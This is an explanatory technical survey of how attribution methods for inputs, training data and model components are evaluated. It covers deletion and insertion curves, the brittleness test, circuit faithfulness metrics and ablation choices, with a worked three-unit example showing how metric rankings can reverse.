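# Evaluating attribution to inputs, training data and model components with shared metrics

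## Attribution to inputs, training data and model components

In machine learning, attribution means assigning numerical scores to possible causes of a model's output, which can be parts of the input, training examples, or internal parts of the model such as neurons. People use the scores to explain single decisions, find mislabelled training examples and decide which parts of a network to edit or remove. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, counted 26 methods for input features alone, all based on removing features and measuring how the output changes.

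Two attribution methods often give different scores for the same output, and there is usually no ground truth to show which is right. Researchers therefore compare methods with metrics, and the results depend heavily on what each metric measures. A *unit* is anything that receives a score, and its *attribution score* is the number a method assigns to it. The *query* is the test example or output whose causes researchers want to score. An *exact intervention* removes or replaces units and measures the new output instead of estimating it.

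### The three kinds

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, sort attribution by what receives the score.

*Input attribution* scores the pixels of an image or the words of a text. Occlusion, an early method from computer vision, leaves the model unchanged and covers one patch of a photograph at a time with a grey square, recording how much the prediction changes. If the classifier's confidence in "dog" drops sharply when the square covers the head but barely changes when it covers the lawn, the head gets a high score and the lawn a low one.

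*Training-data attribution* scores the examples the model learned from. If the same classifier mistakes a wolf for a dog, one can delete a single training photograph, retrain the model on the rest, and run the new model on the wolf image. The difference between the old and new outputs is the deleted photograph's *leave-one-out effect*. Measuring this effect for every photograph requires a full training run each time, and much of the work in this area is on ways to avoid so much retraining.

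*Component attribution* scores the model's own parts. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) studied a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, trained on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. They treated each of its 2,306 convolutional filters as a unit. They set the weights of chosen filters to zero, a form of *ablation*, and measured the margin between the correct class and its strongest rival. In language models the units are often attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) give the example of induction heads, which help a model continue "ABABA" with "B" by finding an earlier "A" and attending to what came after it.

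The same techniques turn up under all of these headings:

- Perturbation changes or removes units and measures the output again.
- Gradient methods compute how steeply the output responds to a tiny change in a unit, and so skip the removal.
- Linear approximation removes many random sets of units, records the outputs, and fits a linear model whose coefficients serve as the scores.

| Technique | Inputs | Training data | Components |
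|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Occlusion: cover a patch of the image | Leave-one-out: delete an example and retrain | Activation patching: swap in a component's activation from a contrasting input |
| Gradients | Integrated gradients: add up gradients on a path from a blank baseline to the input | Influence functions: estimate the effect of slightly reweighting a training example | Attribution patching: estimate the result of activation patching |
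| Linear approximation | LIME: fit to outputs on masked copies of the input | Datamodels: fit to outputs of models trained on random subsets | COAR, the method of Shah and colleagues: fit to outputs after random ablations |

### One field or three

Zhang and colleagues base their position paper on a longer version of this table. They argue that the three kinds of attribution differ mainly in perspective and share their core techniques, and that researchers have been reinventing one another's tools under different names. They also find similar habits across the techniques. SmoothGrad, an input method, averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. TRAK, a data method, averages over several trained models. Studies of components often repeat a corrupted run with fresh noise. The paper marks the table's empty cells as research proposals. *Integrated Influence* (Yang, Gu and Sun, 2025) later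 did something similar to what the paper proposes by applying the idea of a baseline to training data. It moves step by step from the real dataset to a baseline dataset and accumulates each example's influence along the way, much as integrated gradients does for pixels.

Zhang and colleagues claim that the three kinds of attribution also share three evaluation criteria. The first, counterfactual evaluation, compares scores with the measured effect of removing units. Evaluators either keep only the high-scoring units and check whether the output is preserved, or remove them and check whether it falls. The second, task-specific evaluation, tests how useful the scores are for a particular task, but the tasks differ between the three kinds. Input scores help to find changes that flip an output, data scores help to find wrong labels, and component scores help to prune a network. The third is human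 judgement, which they consider valuable but subjective and expensive.

Zhang and colleagues give a fair hearing to the opposing view that these are separate fields with their own standards and have benefited from staying separate. Each kind of attribution competes with other methods in its own field: inherently interpretable models for input attribution, coresets (small subsets chosen to stand in for a whole dataset) for data attribution, and pruning methods for component attribution. Someone choosing training data cares whether a score beats a coreset, and a common framework for pixels and neurons helps little with that.

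Part of the separation was deliberate. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits, meaning small subnetworks that carry out a task, from the pixel-saliency methods that dominated computer vision and were attracting growing scepticism. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) maintain the distinction in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, where they require mechanistic analysis to engage with the model's internals and support causal claims by intervening on them. They judge that training-data attribution meets neither criterion, and that input attribution identifies which inputs matter but not the computation that links them to the output. The benchmarks are divided in the same way, with *MIB* (2025) designed to compare mechanistic methods with one another.

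The meaning of "attribution" is unsettled. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) points out that in language processing, attributing an output generally means finding a source that supports it, whether or not the model trained on that source. It also points out that researchers developed the metrics for supporting sources separately from those for contributing causes.

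Barez and colleagues report that researchers increasingly combine the methods, forming a hypothesis from the model's internals and then checking it against the training data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) goes further by locating an interpretable component and then scoring training examples by their influence on what that component does.

The unifiers have the better case on techniques, because the formulas match, but their case on evaluation is weaker. "Remove the high-scoring units and see what happens" describes a family of procedures, and two procedures in that family can measure different things. The separatists' objection does not settle the matter either, because it concerns what a score explains and leaves open how to check it. We need to look at what "remove" means in each case.

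### One notation, several interventions

For a set of units S, the *value function* v(S) is the model's output for the query when only the units in S remain. This output might be a probability, a loss or a margin. Covert and colleagues used such a function, which they write as u, to organise the methods for attribution to inputs. They showed that each method is defined by how it removes features, which output it tracks and how it summarises the results as one score per feature. They also note that the scheme does not require the units to be input features.

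- For inputs, v(S) is the output of the trained model when some stand-in (zeros, a grey patch, values drawn from other examples) replaces every feature outside S.
- For training data, v(S) is the output of a new model, trained with the same procedure on the examples in S alone. This is the quantity that Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, ask data attribution to predict.
- For components, v(S) is the output of the trained model on the intact query after ablation of every component outside S.

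The symbol v refers to different quantities in the three kinds of attribution. When S is empty, for example, v(∅) for inputs comes from a fully trained model given a blank image. For training data it comes from an untrained network, and for components it comes from a network with all its scored components overwritten. There is little reason to expect these three values to be closely related.

Removal is most literal for training data, because the new model is never trained on the deleted example. But the new model differs from the old one in every weight, and training is also partly random, so two runs on the same S can give different outputs. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this makes v(S) a random variable.

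When an input feature is removed, the value that replaces it is itself an input to the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that implementations commonly use zero or padding values as a baseline, although the model never learned to treat them as missing information. Some replacements also retain information from the original input. Covert and colleagues argue that blurring a region does not fully remove it, because the blurred pixels still depend on the original ones. An older alternative is to train a separate model for each subset of features, but this requires retraining and changes which model the scores describe.

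Component attribution has a similar problem. Shah and colleagues note, in a remark headed "Ablation is not removal", that setting a component's weights to zero leaves it in the network and systematically shifts later activations away from those the network normally produces. Their scores therefore predict the effect of that shift rather than the effect of removing the component.

Disagreements about methods can therefore be disagreements about which intervention to study. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026), which deals with systems whose later training data depend on what they learned earlier, finds that papers on such systems usually disagree about which counterfactual to study and seldom about the quality of an estimator. For inputs, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that most methods compute associations relative to some reference distribution, and that these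 are causal effects only under assumptions that authors rarely state. For example, changing a patient's age in a model's input shows how the model responds to the new number, but not what would happen to an older patient.

### Three units, two of them redundant

A small example shows that scores can disagree even when everyone agrees on v(S). Of three units, a, b and c, either a or b alone raises the output by 1, and having both adds nothing more. Unit c adds 0.4 regardless of which other units are present.

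| S | ∅ | a | b | c | ab | ac | bc | abc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v(S) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Units a and b could be two words in a film review, either of which alone marks it as favourable. They could also be two near-identical training photographs, or two attention heads that perform the same function.

The leave-one-out score of a unit is the drop in value when that unit is removed from the full set. For a, this is v(abc) − v(bc) = 1.4 − 1.4 = 0, because a is redundant when b is present. By the same reasoning, b gets 0. For c, the score is v(abc) − v(ab) = 1.4 − 1 = 0.4. The score vector for (a, b, c) is therefore (0, 0, 0.4).

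Another method adds each unit on its own to the empty set. Then a scores v(a) − v(∅) = 1, b scores 1 and c scores 0.4, so the vector is (1, 1, 0.4).

A compromise is to average a unit's marginal effect, the change it makes on joining a set, over all subsets that lack it. Unit a can join ∅, b, c or bc, and its effects are 1, 0, 1 and 0, which average 0.5. Unit b also gets 0.5. Unit c always adds 0.4, so the vector is (0.5, 0.5, 0.4). Game theorists call this average the Banzhaf value. The better-known Shapley value weights subsets by their size and happens to give the same numbers in this example.

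| Score | a | b | c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Each unit alone | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Average marginal effect | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

Unit c is the only one that matters under leave-one-out, but it matters least under either of the other scores. All the numbers come from exact interventions on the same table, so they have no estimation error. Each vector is correct for a different *target quantity*, the causal effect that a score is meant to estimate.

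Covert and colleagues warn that removing features one at a time can give near-zero scores to correlated features that matter a great deal together. They prefer the Shapley value, whose scores add up to the whole change in output (here 1.4). Yang and colleagues make a similar complaint about leave-one-out scores for training data. Still, 0 is the right answer for someone who plans to delete only unit a. The averages also need more measurements. Three units need eight, and the number doubles with each further unit. *Bergson* (2026), a software library for data attribution, calls exact Shapley computation infeasible for even tiny datasets because every subset needs its own training run. Researchers can measure every subset and compute reference scores from the results only in very small cases, as *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) does.

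Researchers measure agreement with correlation coefficients, which run from −1 to 1. Pearson correlation measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line when plotted against each other. Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so only the order of the values counts. Kendall correlation compares the number of item pairs that the two lists put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders. The choice varies by field. Shah and colleagues use Pearson to compare predicted with measured outputs for components, while Park and colleagues use Spearman for training data, in what they call the linear datamodeling score.

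In the toy example, the leave-one-out scores and the average marginal effects have a correlation of −1 on all three coefficients (with the usual correction for ties in Kendall's). The each-unit-alone scores have a correlation of exactly 1 with the averages, but a leads c by 0.6 in the former and only 0.1 in the latter, so a perfect correlation does not rule out a large difference in size.

Suppose a metric checks attribution scores by deleting one unit at a time, and a method that returns (0, 0, 0.4) gets a perfect score. If the metric keeps one unit at a time instead, the same method gets −1, the worst possible score, and a method that returns (1, 1, 0.4) ranks first. The ranking reverses even though both versions of the metric use the same table of values. Comparisons across inputs, training data and components also change the intervention that produces those values. Does a metric built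 for one of these targets still compare methods validly on another?

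## Deletion and insertion curves

Evaluators can check the attribution scores for an input by removing its features in order of score and recording how fast the output falls. This needs no retraining. For one query and one attribution method, the steps are:

1. Rank the units from highest score to lowest.
2. Record the model's output on the intact input.
3. Replace the top-ranked unit with a stand-in, such as a black patch, and record the output again.
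4. Replace the next unit too, leaving the earlier ones replaced, and continue to the end of the ranking.
5. Plot the outputs against the share of units removed and compute the area under this *deletion curve*.

If the output depends on the top-ranked units, the deletion curve drops early, so a smaller area under it is better. An *insertion curve* starts from an input made entirely of stand-ins and restores the original units in the same order. A good ranking makes the output rise early, so a larger area is better. Evaluators compare methods by averaging the areas over many queries.

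In *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) describe an albatross photograph with a deletion area of 0.27. They interpret this to mean that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the classifier completely stops detecting the bird. This interpretation is loose, because a curve that declines slowly and one that drops suddenly can have the same area under them, but it gives a sense of scale.

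The curves use only the order of the scores. In the three-unit example, the vectors (1, 1, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) therefore produce the same curves if the evaluator breaks the tie between a and b the same way for both.

### From pixel flipping to RISE

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) traces the procedure to Bach and colleagues, who in 2015 flipped the pixels of binary images in order of relevance. Samek and colleagues then extended this *pixel flipping* to colour images. According to Hama and colleagues, Samek's group replaced blocks of 9 × 9 pixels with random noise, partly to make the images look unlike natural ones. They stopped after 100 blocks, about a sixth of the picture, and averaged the curves over many images.

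The names "deletion" and "insertion" come from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). RISE is an attribution method that dims random parts of an image and gives high scores to pixels that tend to be visible when the output is high. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko wanted a test that did not rely on human judgement. Researchers usually compared a saliency map (the scores drawn as an image) with a box that a person had drawn around the object. This penalises a correct map if the classifier recognises a car partly by the road.

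Petsiuk and colleagues replaced missing pixels differently for the two scores. For deletion, they set pixels to a constant value, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. For insertion, they started from a blurred copy of the image, because a classifier can classify an oval patch on a plain canvas as a balloon. Both choices are sensible, but they make the two scores differ in replacement value as well as direction, so either difference could explain a disagreement between the scores.

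### How redundancy reverses the order

The toy example, with its redundant units a and b, keeps the replacement fixed and changes only the direction. A curve's start and end values are the same for every order. Hama and colleagues note that evaluators can therefore leave them out without changing the difference between two orders. With three units, only two intermediate values need to be added up.

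| Order | Deletion values | Sum (lower is better) | Insertion values | Sum (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | v(bc) = 1.4, v(c) = 0.4 | 1.8 | v(a) = 1, v(ab) = 1 | 2.0 |
| a, c, b | v(bc) = 1.4, v(b) = 1 | 2.4 | v(a) = 1, v(ac) = 1.4 | 2.4 |
| c, a, b | v(ab) = 1, v(b) = 1 | 2.0 | v(c) = 0.4, v(ac) = 1.4 | 1.8 |

Deletion favours the order a, b, c, while insertion favours a, c, b. Units a and b are redundant, so lowering the output requires removing both, and b should be removed right after a. When inserting, adding b after a has no further effect, so c should come before b.

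Hama and colleagues give a formula that covers the general case. For a set of units u, let Δ_u be the part of the effect of changing all of u that the effects of its smaller subsets do not account for. Let ⌈u⌉ be the position in the order of the last member of u. For n units, the area, with endpoints included, is

AUC = Σ_u (n − ⌈u⌉ + 1) Δ_u,

where the sum runs over all subsets and the empty set contributes the starting value. An interaction enters the curve only when its last member changes, and then stays in every later point.

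For insertion in the toy example, Δ_a = Δ_b = 1, Δ_c = 0.4 and Δ_ab = −1, with all other interactions zero. The −1 lowers the area, so a good insertion order delays it by putting b last. Deletion uses the full set as its reference point, which gives Δ_a = Δ_b = 0, Δ_c = −0.4 and, as before, Δ_ab = −1. Deletion aims for a low area, so a good order includes the −1 as early as possible.

The conflict disappears if the model has no interactions, because sorting by Shapley value then gives the best order for both tests. Hama and colleagues prove that this order is also best for any increasing function of an additive model, such as logistic regression. When the model has interactions, another order can score better than the Shapley order.

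In the toy example, a method that gives a and b equal scores cannot reliably produce the best insertion order, which places c between them. Equal scores put c above both or below both, unless all three tie. The leave-one-out scores (0, 0, 0.4) put c first. That order comes last on insertion and only second on deletion, even though leave-one-out scores are exact for the removal of any single unit.

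Some evaluators only delete, but they do it in two orders, most relevant first and least relevant first. A good method should keep the least-relevant-first curve high. With the same stand-in, this curve is an insertion curve read backwards. For example, deleting b and then c from the full set leaves ac and then a, and inserting in the order a, c, b passes through the same sets in reverse. Disagreements between the two deletion orders are therefore the same kind as disagreements between deletion and insertion.

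### Disagreements on real images

On photographs, there are large reversals between the insertion and deletion rankings. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) scored several methods on 100 images from the labelled photograph collection ImageNet. RISE scored 0.50 on insertion and LIME 0.34, both better than the 0.28 scored by LRP and DeepLIFT, which pass the output backwards through the network layer by layer. On deletion, where lower scores are better, LRP and DeepLIFT both scored 0.014, compared with 0.044 for RISE and 0.051 for LIME.

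*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) attributes this pattern to the shape of the maps. Deletion favours sharp maps that pick out a few decisive regions, while insertion favours spread-out maps that bring in secondary evidence early. Making the paper's own maps coarser improved their insertion score, and making them sharper improved their deletion score. The paper argues for preferring deletion because it stays closer to the real image, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary blank. This is reasonable, although the paper's own method is strongest on deletion.

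Tomsett and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They trained one convolutional network on CIFAR-10 to 86% accuracy and scored all 10,000 test images with four attribution methods:

- sensitivity, the size of the gradient at each pixel
- gradient × input
- deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP
- SHAP, which approximates Shapley values

As a control, they added an edge detector, which does not use the network. They replaced up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels, one at a time, with either the dataset mean or a random colour.

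When the most relevant pixels were removed first, gradient × input ranked top under mean replacement and SHAP ranked top under random colours. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, both replacements gave the same ranking, which was the opposite of the earlier one under mean replacement. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, SHAP came third, and gradient × input came last.

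A metric that gives its best score to a method that ignores the model has a serious problem. Tomsett and colleagues attribute this result partly to replacing pixels with the mean. Edge-like maps give low scores to large areas of even colour, where this replacement destroys little information. Replacing pixels along an edge changes its contrast but leaves it visible, so the same maps look poor when their highest-scored pixels are replaced first.

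The sign of the scores also mattered. Gradient × input and SHAP produce negative scores, so "least relevant first" starts by removing the pixels that supposedly count against the prediction. The network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so removing those pixels could barely raise its output. On the 1,600 images where confidence was 80% or lower, methods with negative scores did better than random.

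Even with the metric fixed, the ranking of methods varied from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when every image gives the same ranking and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. Researchers often treat values under 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest value in the study was 0.48. Without the edge detector, which the metrics ranked more consistently than the real methods, the highest was 0.37. Tomsett and colleagues tested only one small network, so they present their results as a demonstration that these metrics *can* fail. Still, the variation means that an average over 10,000 images is a poor guide to whether a particular explanation is trustworthy.

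### The choice of replacement

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, varied the replacement much more widely. They combined five replacements, four patch sizes and two versions of the ResNet-50 image classifier into 40 set-ups, and ranked standard attribution methods in each on 100 ImageNet images. The 40 set-ups produced 17 different rankings when the most influential patches were removed first, and 23 when the least influential were removed first.

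| Replacement | Most influential first | Least influential first |
|---|---|---|
| Patches from a random training image | Integrated gradients, LRP, saliency | LRP, saliency, integrated gradients |
| Patches painted in by a diffusion model | LRP, saliency, integrated gradients | Integrated gradients, LRP, saliency |

Changing either the removal order or the replacement moves integrated gradients from first place to last, but changing both returns it to first. Blücher and colleagues warn that someone promoting a new method could choose whichever set-up suits it.

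They explain much of the variation by the curve for a *random* removal order. If the output survives random removal well, that curve is high. A good method then has plenty of room to beat it by removing the most influential items first, which pushes the output down, but little room to beat it by removing the least influential first, which keeps the output up. If the output collapses whatever is removed first, the opposite holds. Across the 40 set-ups, the separation between methods correlated with the area under the random curve at 0.88 for most-influential-first and −0.92 for least-influential-first. Each order therefore distinguishes methods well only in certain set-ups, and rankings from other set-ups are very noisy.

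The height of the random curve depended mainly on the replacement, and much less on the model or the size or shape of the patches. But a replacement that is neutral for one model may not be neutral for another. One of the two ResNet-50s was trained on heavily altered images and had learned to ignore blank patches. It stayed confident on mean-coloured images where the other ResNet-50 lost confidence.

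Blücher and colleagues treat a high random curve as a sign that the altered images are reliable, but it could also mean that the replacement has restored some of what the evaluator meant to remove. For example, a diffusion model that sees most of a dog may well paint the missing ear. Simple replacements can leak information too. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) found that filling each segment of an image with its own mean colour hid less information from the classifier than filling every segment with one fixed colour.

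The results also depend on whether deleted pixels are replaced with black or white. *A matter of attitude* (2023) compared maps of positive and negative evidence and found that deletion to black favoured the positive maps, while deletion to white favoured the negative ones. Deletion has no effect on pixels that already have the replacement colour.

Another difficulty is that a falling output may show that the removed pixels mattered, or only that the model has never seen images with so many pixels missing. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) used random masking to show that both effects contribute to the decline. Retraining the model on altered images is one response, but Song, Cha and Seo (2026) find in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that it introduces its own bias. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) avoid the problem by using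 synthetic birds, because they can remove a whole body part instead of covering it up, which is not possible with ordinary photographs.

The point at which the evaluator stops can also affect how methods rank, because their curves can cross. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) reports tests in which integrated gradients produced by far the fastest initial drop but then stalled, so it would look better on a short curve than on a complete one.

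Blücher and colleagues propose subtracting the most-influential-first area from the least-influential-first area. This *symmetric relevance gain* cut the number of distinct rankings across the 40 set-ups from 17 and 23 to 7, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring methods low in the table. In the toy example, it is the insertion sum minus the deletion sum, which gives 0.2 for the order a, b, c; 0 for a, c, b; and −0.2 for c, a, b.

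The combined score is clearly better for anyone who wants a stable benchmark, but it averages over two questions, and the matching curve is still the better choice for someone who cares about only one of them. Stability also doesn't prove that the score is correct. Shapley values computed by covering patches scored highest, at 0.47 against 0.35 for LRP, but the benchmark also works by covering patches. Blücher and colleagues checked whether this favoured the Shapley values by computing them with a different replacement for the covered patches than the benchmark used, and the worst of these mismatched versions still scored 0.40.

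### The brittleness test for training data

The counterpart for training data is the *subset-removal test*, or *brittleness test*. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, credit the protocol to Singla and colleagues (2023) and run a version adapted from Bae and colleagues (2024). They train a model on the full dataset and choose test examples that it classifies correctly, 100 for each of two image datasets and 50 for a text dataset. For each test example, they delete the M training examples with the highest attribution scores, retrain from scratch, and check whether the new model misclassifies the test example. They plot the share of test examples misclassified after retraining against M, and a higher share indicates better attribution.

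| Step | Deletion curve | Brittleness test |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Features of the query | Training examples, scored for the query |
| Remove | Overwrite features and keep the model | Delete examples and train a new model |
| Measure | The output after each removal | Whether the prediction flips |
| Summarise | Area under the curve | Share of queries flipped for each M |
| Cost of one point | One forward pass | One training run |

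Testing 100 queries at ten values of M can require 1,000 training runs for each attribution method, before any repeats. To reduce the number of runs, Tailor and colleagues stop testing a query once it has flipped. The plotted share of flipped queries therefore never falls, because a query still counts as flipped even if a larger removal would flip it back. Training is partly random, so each extra run also adds another chance of an accidental flip. They include a baseline that deletes random examples, which shows how much of the total accidental flips could explain.

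Evaluators need to consider signs in both tests because a training example can push the model towards the right answer for a query or away from it. Deleting an example that pushes away makes a flip less likely. Influence functions produce signed scores, so an evaluator can pick out the supporting examples. Tailor and colleagues propose unsigned scores, which measure how much an example reduces uncertainty about the prediction, whichever way it pushes the model.

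In their version of the test, Tailor and colleagues delete only examples with the same label as the query. They say they did this because some methods already favour examples of the same class, and they acknowledge that it may have amplified the strong results of their own methods. The restriction probably also helps unsigned scores, since examples of the same class usually support the prediction.

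The restriction also limits how much data the test can remove. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten equal classes, so deleting every candidate would remove only a tenth of the dataset. A complete deletion curve for an image continues until nothing is left. The brittleness test covers only the beginning of such a curve, where the training set is still nearly intact, so it has no equivalent of the almost blank images that cause so much trouble later in an image's curve.

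Redundancy still matters when only a few examples are removed from the full dataset. Suppose the prediction in the toy example flips when the output falls below 0.5. No single deletion flips it. Deleting a and b does, because the output drops to 0.4, but deleting c and either of the others leaves the output at 1. Leave-one-out scores rank c first, so deleting the top M = 2 examples does not flip the prediction. Average marginal effects rank a and b highest, so deleting the top two flips it.

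Tailor and colleagues criticise methods that score examples one by one and take the top M, because such methods can count near-duplicates repeatedly. But removal may require taking out all the duplicates. Repetition is wasteful in the training-data version of insertion, where researchers train a model on only the top-scored examples. Tailor and colleagues also do this, which they call coreset selection.

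Evaluators who delete training examples don't have to choose a replacement, a choice that caused much disagreement for images. But recording only whether a prediction flips discards information about how much the output changed. A query that the original model barely got right may flip after a few deletions. If the model got it right by a wide margin, deleting the most influential examples may greatly reduce the output without flipping the prediction, and the test records no effect.

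## Ablation tests for model components

Researchers test whether a component matters for a task by ablating it and measuring how the task output changes. To test a circuit, they usually ablate everything outside it and check whether the model can still do the task. Neither test requires retraining the model.

The most studied case is *indirect object identification* (IOI) in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers usually track the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". In 2023, Wang and colleagues published a circuit for this task, worked out by hand.

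Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, define a circuit as a set of edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them. They pair each clean prompt with a corrupted one, in which a third name replaces the second "John", so that the model no longer has a reason to prefer "Mary". During the test on the clean prompt, each component v receives

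input to v = Σ_u [i_uv · z_u + (1 − i_uv) · z′_u],

where i_uv is 1 if the edge from u to v belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't. The output of u during the test is z_u, and its output on the corrupted prompt is z′_u. With every edge in the circuit this is an ordinary clean run, and with none it is a corrupted run.

### Normalised faithfulness

Hanna and colleagues score a circuit's faithfulness as

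(m − b′) / (b − b′),

where m is the circuit's performance, b is the full model's performance on clean inputs and b′ is its performance on corrupted inputs. (This b has nothing to do with unit b in the toy example.) If the full model has a logit difference of 3 on clean prompts and −1 on corrupted ones, a circuit that reaches 2.4 scores 3.4/4 = 0.85. Hanna and colleagues look for circuits that reach at least this level with 1–2% of the model's edges.

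A circuit that reaches a logit difference of 4 scores 5/4 = 1.25. Scores can exceed 1 because some components lower the logit difference, and ablating them improves performance. Such a circuit does the task better than the full model, so it describes the model poorly.

A faithfulness score of exactly 1 can also be misleading. In the toy example, the circuit {a, c} matches the full model, with v(ac) = 1.4, but omits unit b, which duplicates a. A *completeness* test ablates the circuit itself and applies the same formula. According to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0, because nothing outside it can do the task. Ablating a and c leaves v(b) = 1, so completeness is 1/1.4, or about 0.71.

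Whether a test starts from a clean or a corrupted run also matters for single components. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes corrupting an activation in a clean run, which tests whether it is necessary, from restoring a clean activation in a corrupted run, which tests whether it is sufficient. Corrupting only unit a leaves the output at 1.4, while restoring only unit a raises the output from 0 to 1.

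Ablating a whole circuit calls for a control, since removing any large part of a network does damage. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compare the circuit with randomly chosen components of the same number and type. They calculate the circuit's necessity as the accuracy after ablating the control minus the accuracy after ablating the circuit, divided by the intact model's accuracy. If accuracy is 90% for the intact model, 80% after ablating the control and 35% after ablating the circuit, the circuit's necessity is 0.5.

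They also ablated the circuits of other tasks. When circuits were found with one gradient-based method, ablating a task's own attention heads and MLP blocks (the layers that process each text position separately) lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. A circuit can therefore pass the necessity test mostly because it contains parts that every task depends on. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks.

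### The circuit-size curve

Larger circuits tend to be more faithful, and the whole model always scores 1. *MIB* therefore measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and plots the score f against the share of edges kept, k. This is an insertion curve for components. Two metrics summarise it:

- The integrated circuit performance ratio, CPR = ∫ f dk, is the area under the curve, and higher is better.
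- The integrated circuit-model distance, CMD = ∫ |1 − f| dk, is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better.

*MIB* separates CPR from CMD because researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two aims. Some wanted to find the components that help with a task, and others wanted to find every component that affects it, including harmful ones. A faithfulness curve that sits at 0.5 for half the circuit sizes and 1.5 for the other half has a CPR of 1, which looks perfect, but a CMD of 0.5.

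In practice, curves can go far above 1. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 for the same method on IOI in Gemma-2 2B. No single curve can have both values, because a curve that averages 3.20 must be at least 2.20 away from 1 on average. The two numbers must describe different circuits, presumably built from the most positive edge scores for CPR and from the largest absolute scores for CMD. Hanna and colleagues note that choosing edges by signed score gives better-performing circuits but discards components with important negative effects.

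The areas also give small circuits very little weight. Circuits with up to 2% of the edges, the sizes Hanna and colleagues care about, take up 2% of the horizontal axis. Half of the axis lies between the last two measured sizes, 50% and 100%, where *MIB* draws a straight line. With this interpolation, a method whose circuits recover nothing until they contain more than half the edges gets a CMD of 0.75, and random rankings score between 0.68 and 0.75. The left end of the curve is more informative than either area for anyone who wants a small circuit.

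### What to put in place of an activation

Suppose that an activation h is 7 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 5 when it is singular, and that both are equally common. Later layers turn it into a preference for "are" over "is" equal to 2(h − 6). The clean output for a plural sentence is then 2, and ablating h gives the following:

| Ablation | New value of h | Output | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
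| Zero | 0 | −12 | Does the task need anything from this component, including what never changes? |
| Mean | 6 | 0 | Does it need what varies between the reference prompts? |
| Resampled, from a random prompt | 7 or 5 | 2 or −2 | What happens if the component carries information about an unrelated prompt? |
| Counterfactual, from a paired prompt | 5 | −2 | Does the component carry the difference between these two prompts? |
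| Noise | 7 plus a random number | Scattered around 2 | How sensitive is the output to disturbance? |
| Optimised constant | 6 | 0 | How well can the model do if the component ignores the prompt? |

In this example, zero ablation produces an output six times as large as any real sentence does, even though zero looks like the neutral choice. Mean ablation stays closer to normal values, although no sentence produces an h of 6 either. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) lists three objections that earlier work raised to mean ablation: it puts the model in unnatural states, its effect on performance is unpredictable, and it removes variation that the model may rely on. The paper uses it anyway, on the grounds that it gives much more complete circuits than activation patching. This makes sense because patching from a paired prompt preserves the information the two prompts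 share, so the components that carry it look unnecessary.

Resampled and counterfactual values are each realistic alone, but they may be inconsistent with activations from the current prompt. Researchers usually add noise to the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the words at the model's input. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), the noise has three times the embeddings' standard deviation. Adding it to the second mention of the repeated name in IOI cut the probability of the right answer from 0.481 to 0.129. Noise only partly hides the original value and can push the model's activations outside their usual range, whereas swapping one name for another gives a normal prompt.

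The mean also depends on the prompts used to compute it. In the discussion below the forum post *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, a reader observed that ablating with a mean over general web text should work as well as zero ablation for finding the components that make GPT-2 output a name at all. A mean over IOI prompts preserves that information, because every IOI prompt calls for a name. This correction was accepted in a reply. A description of mean ablation is therefore incomplete unless it names the dataset used to compute the mean.

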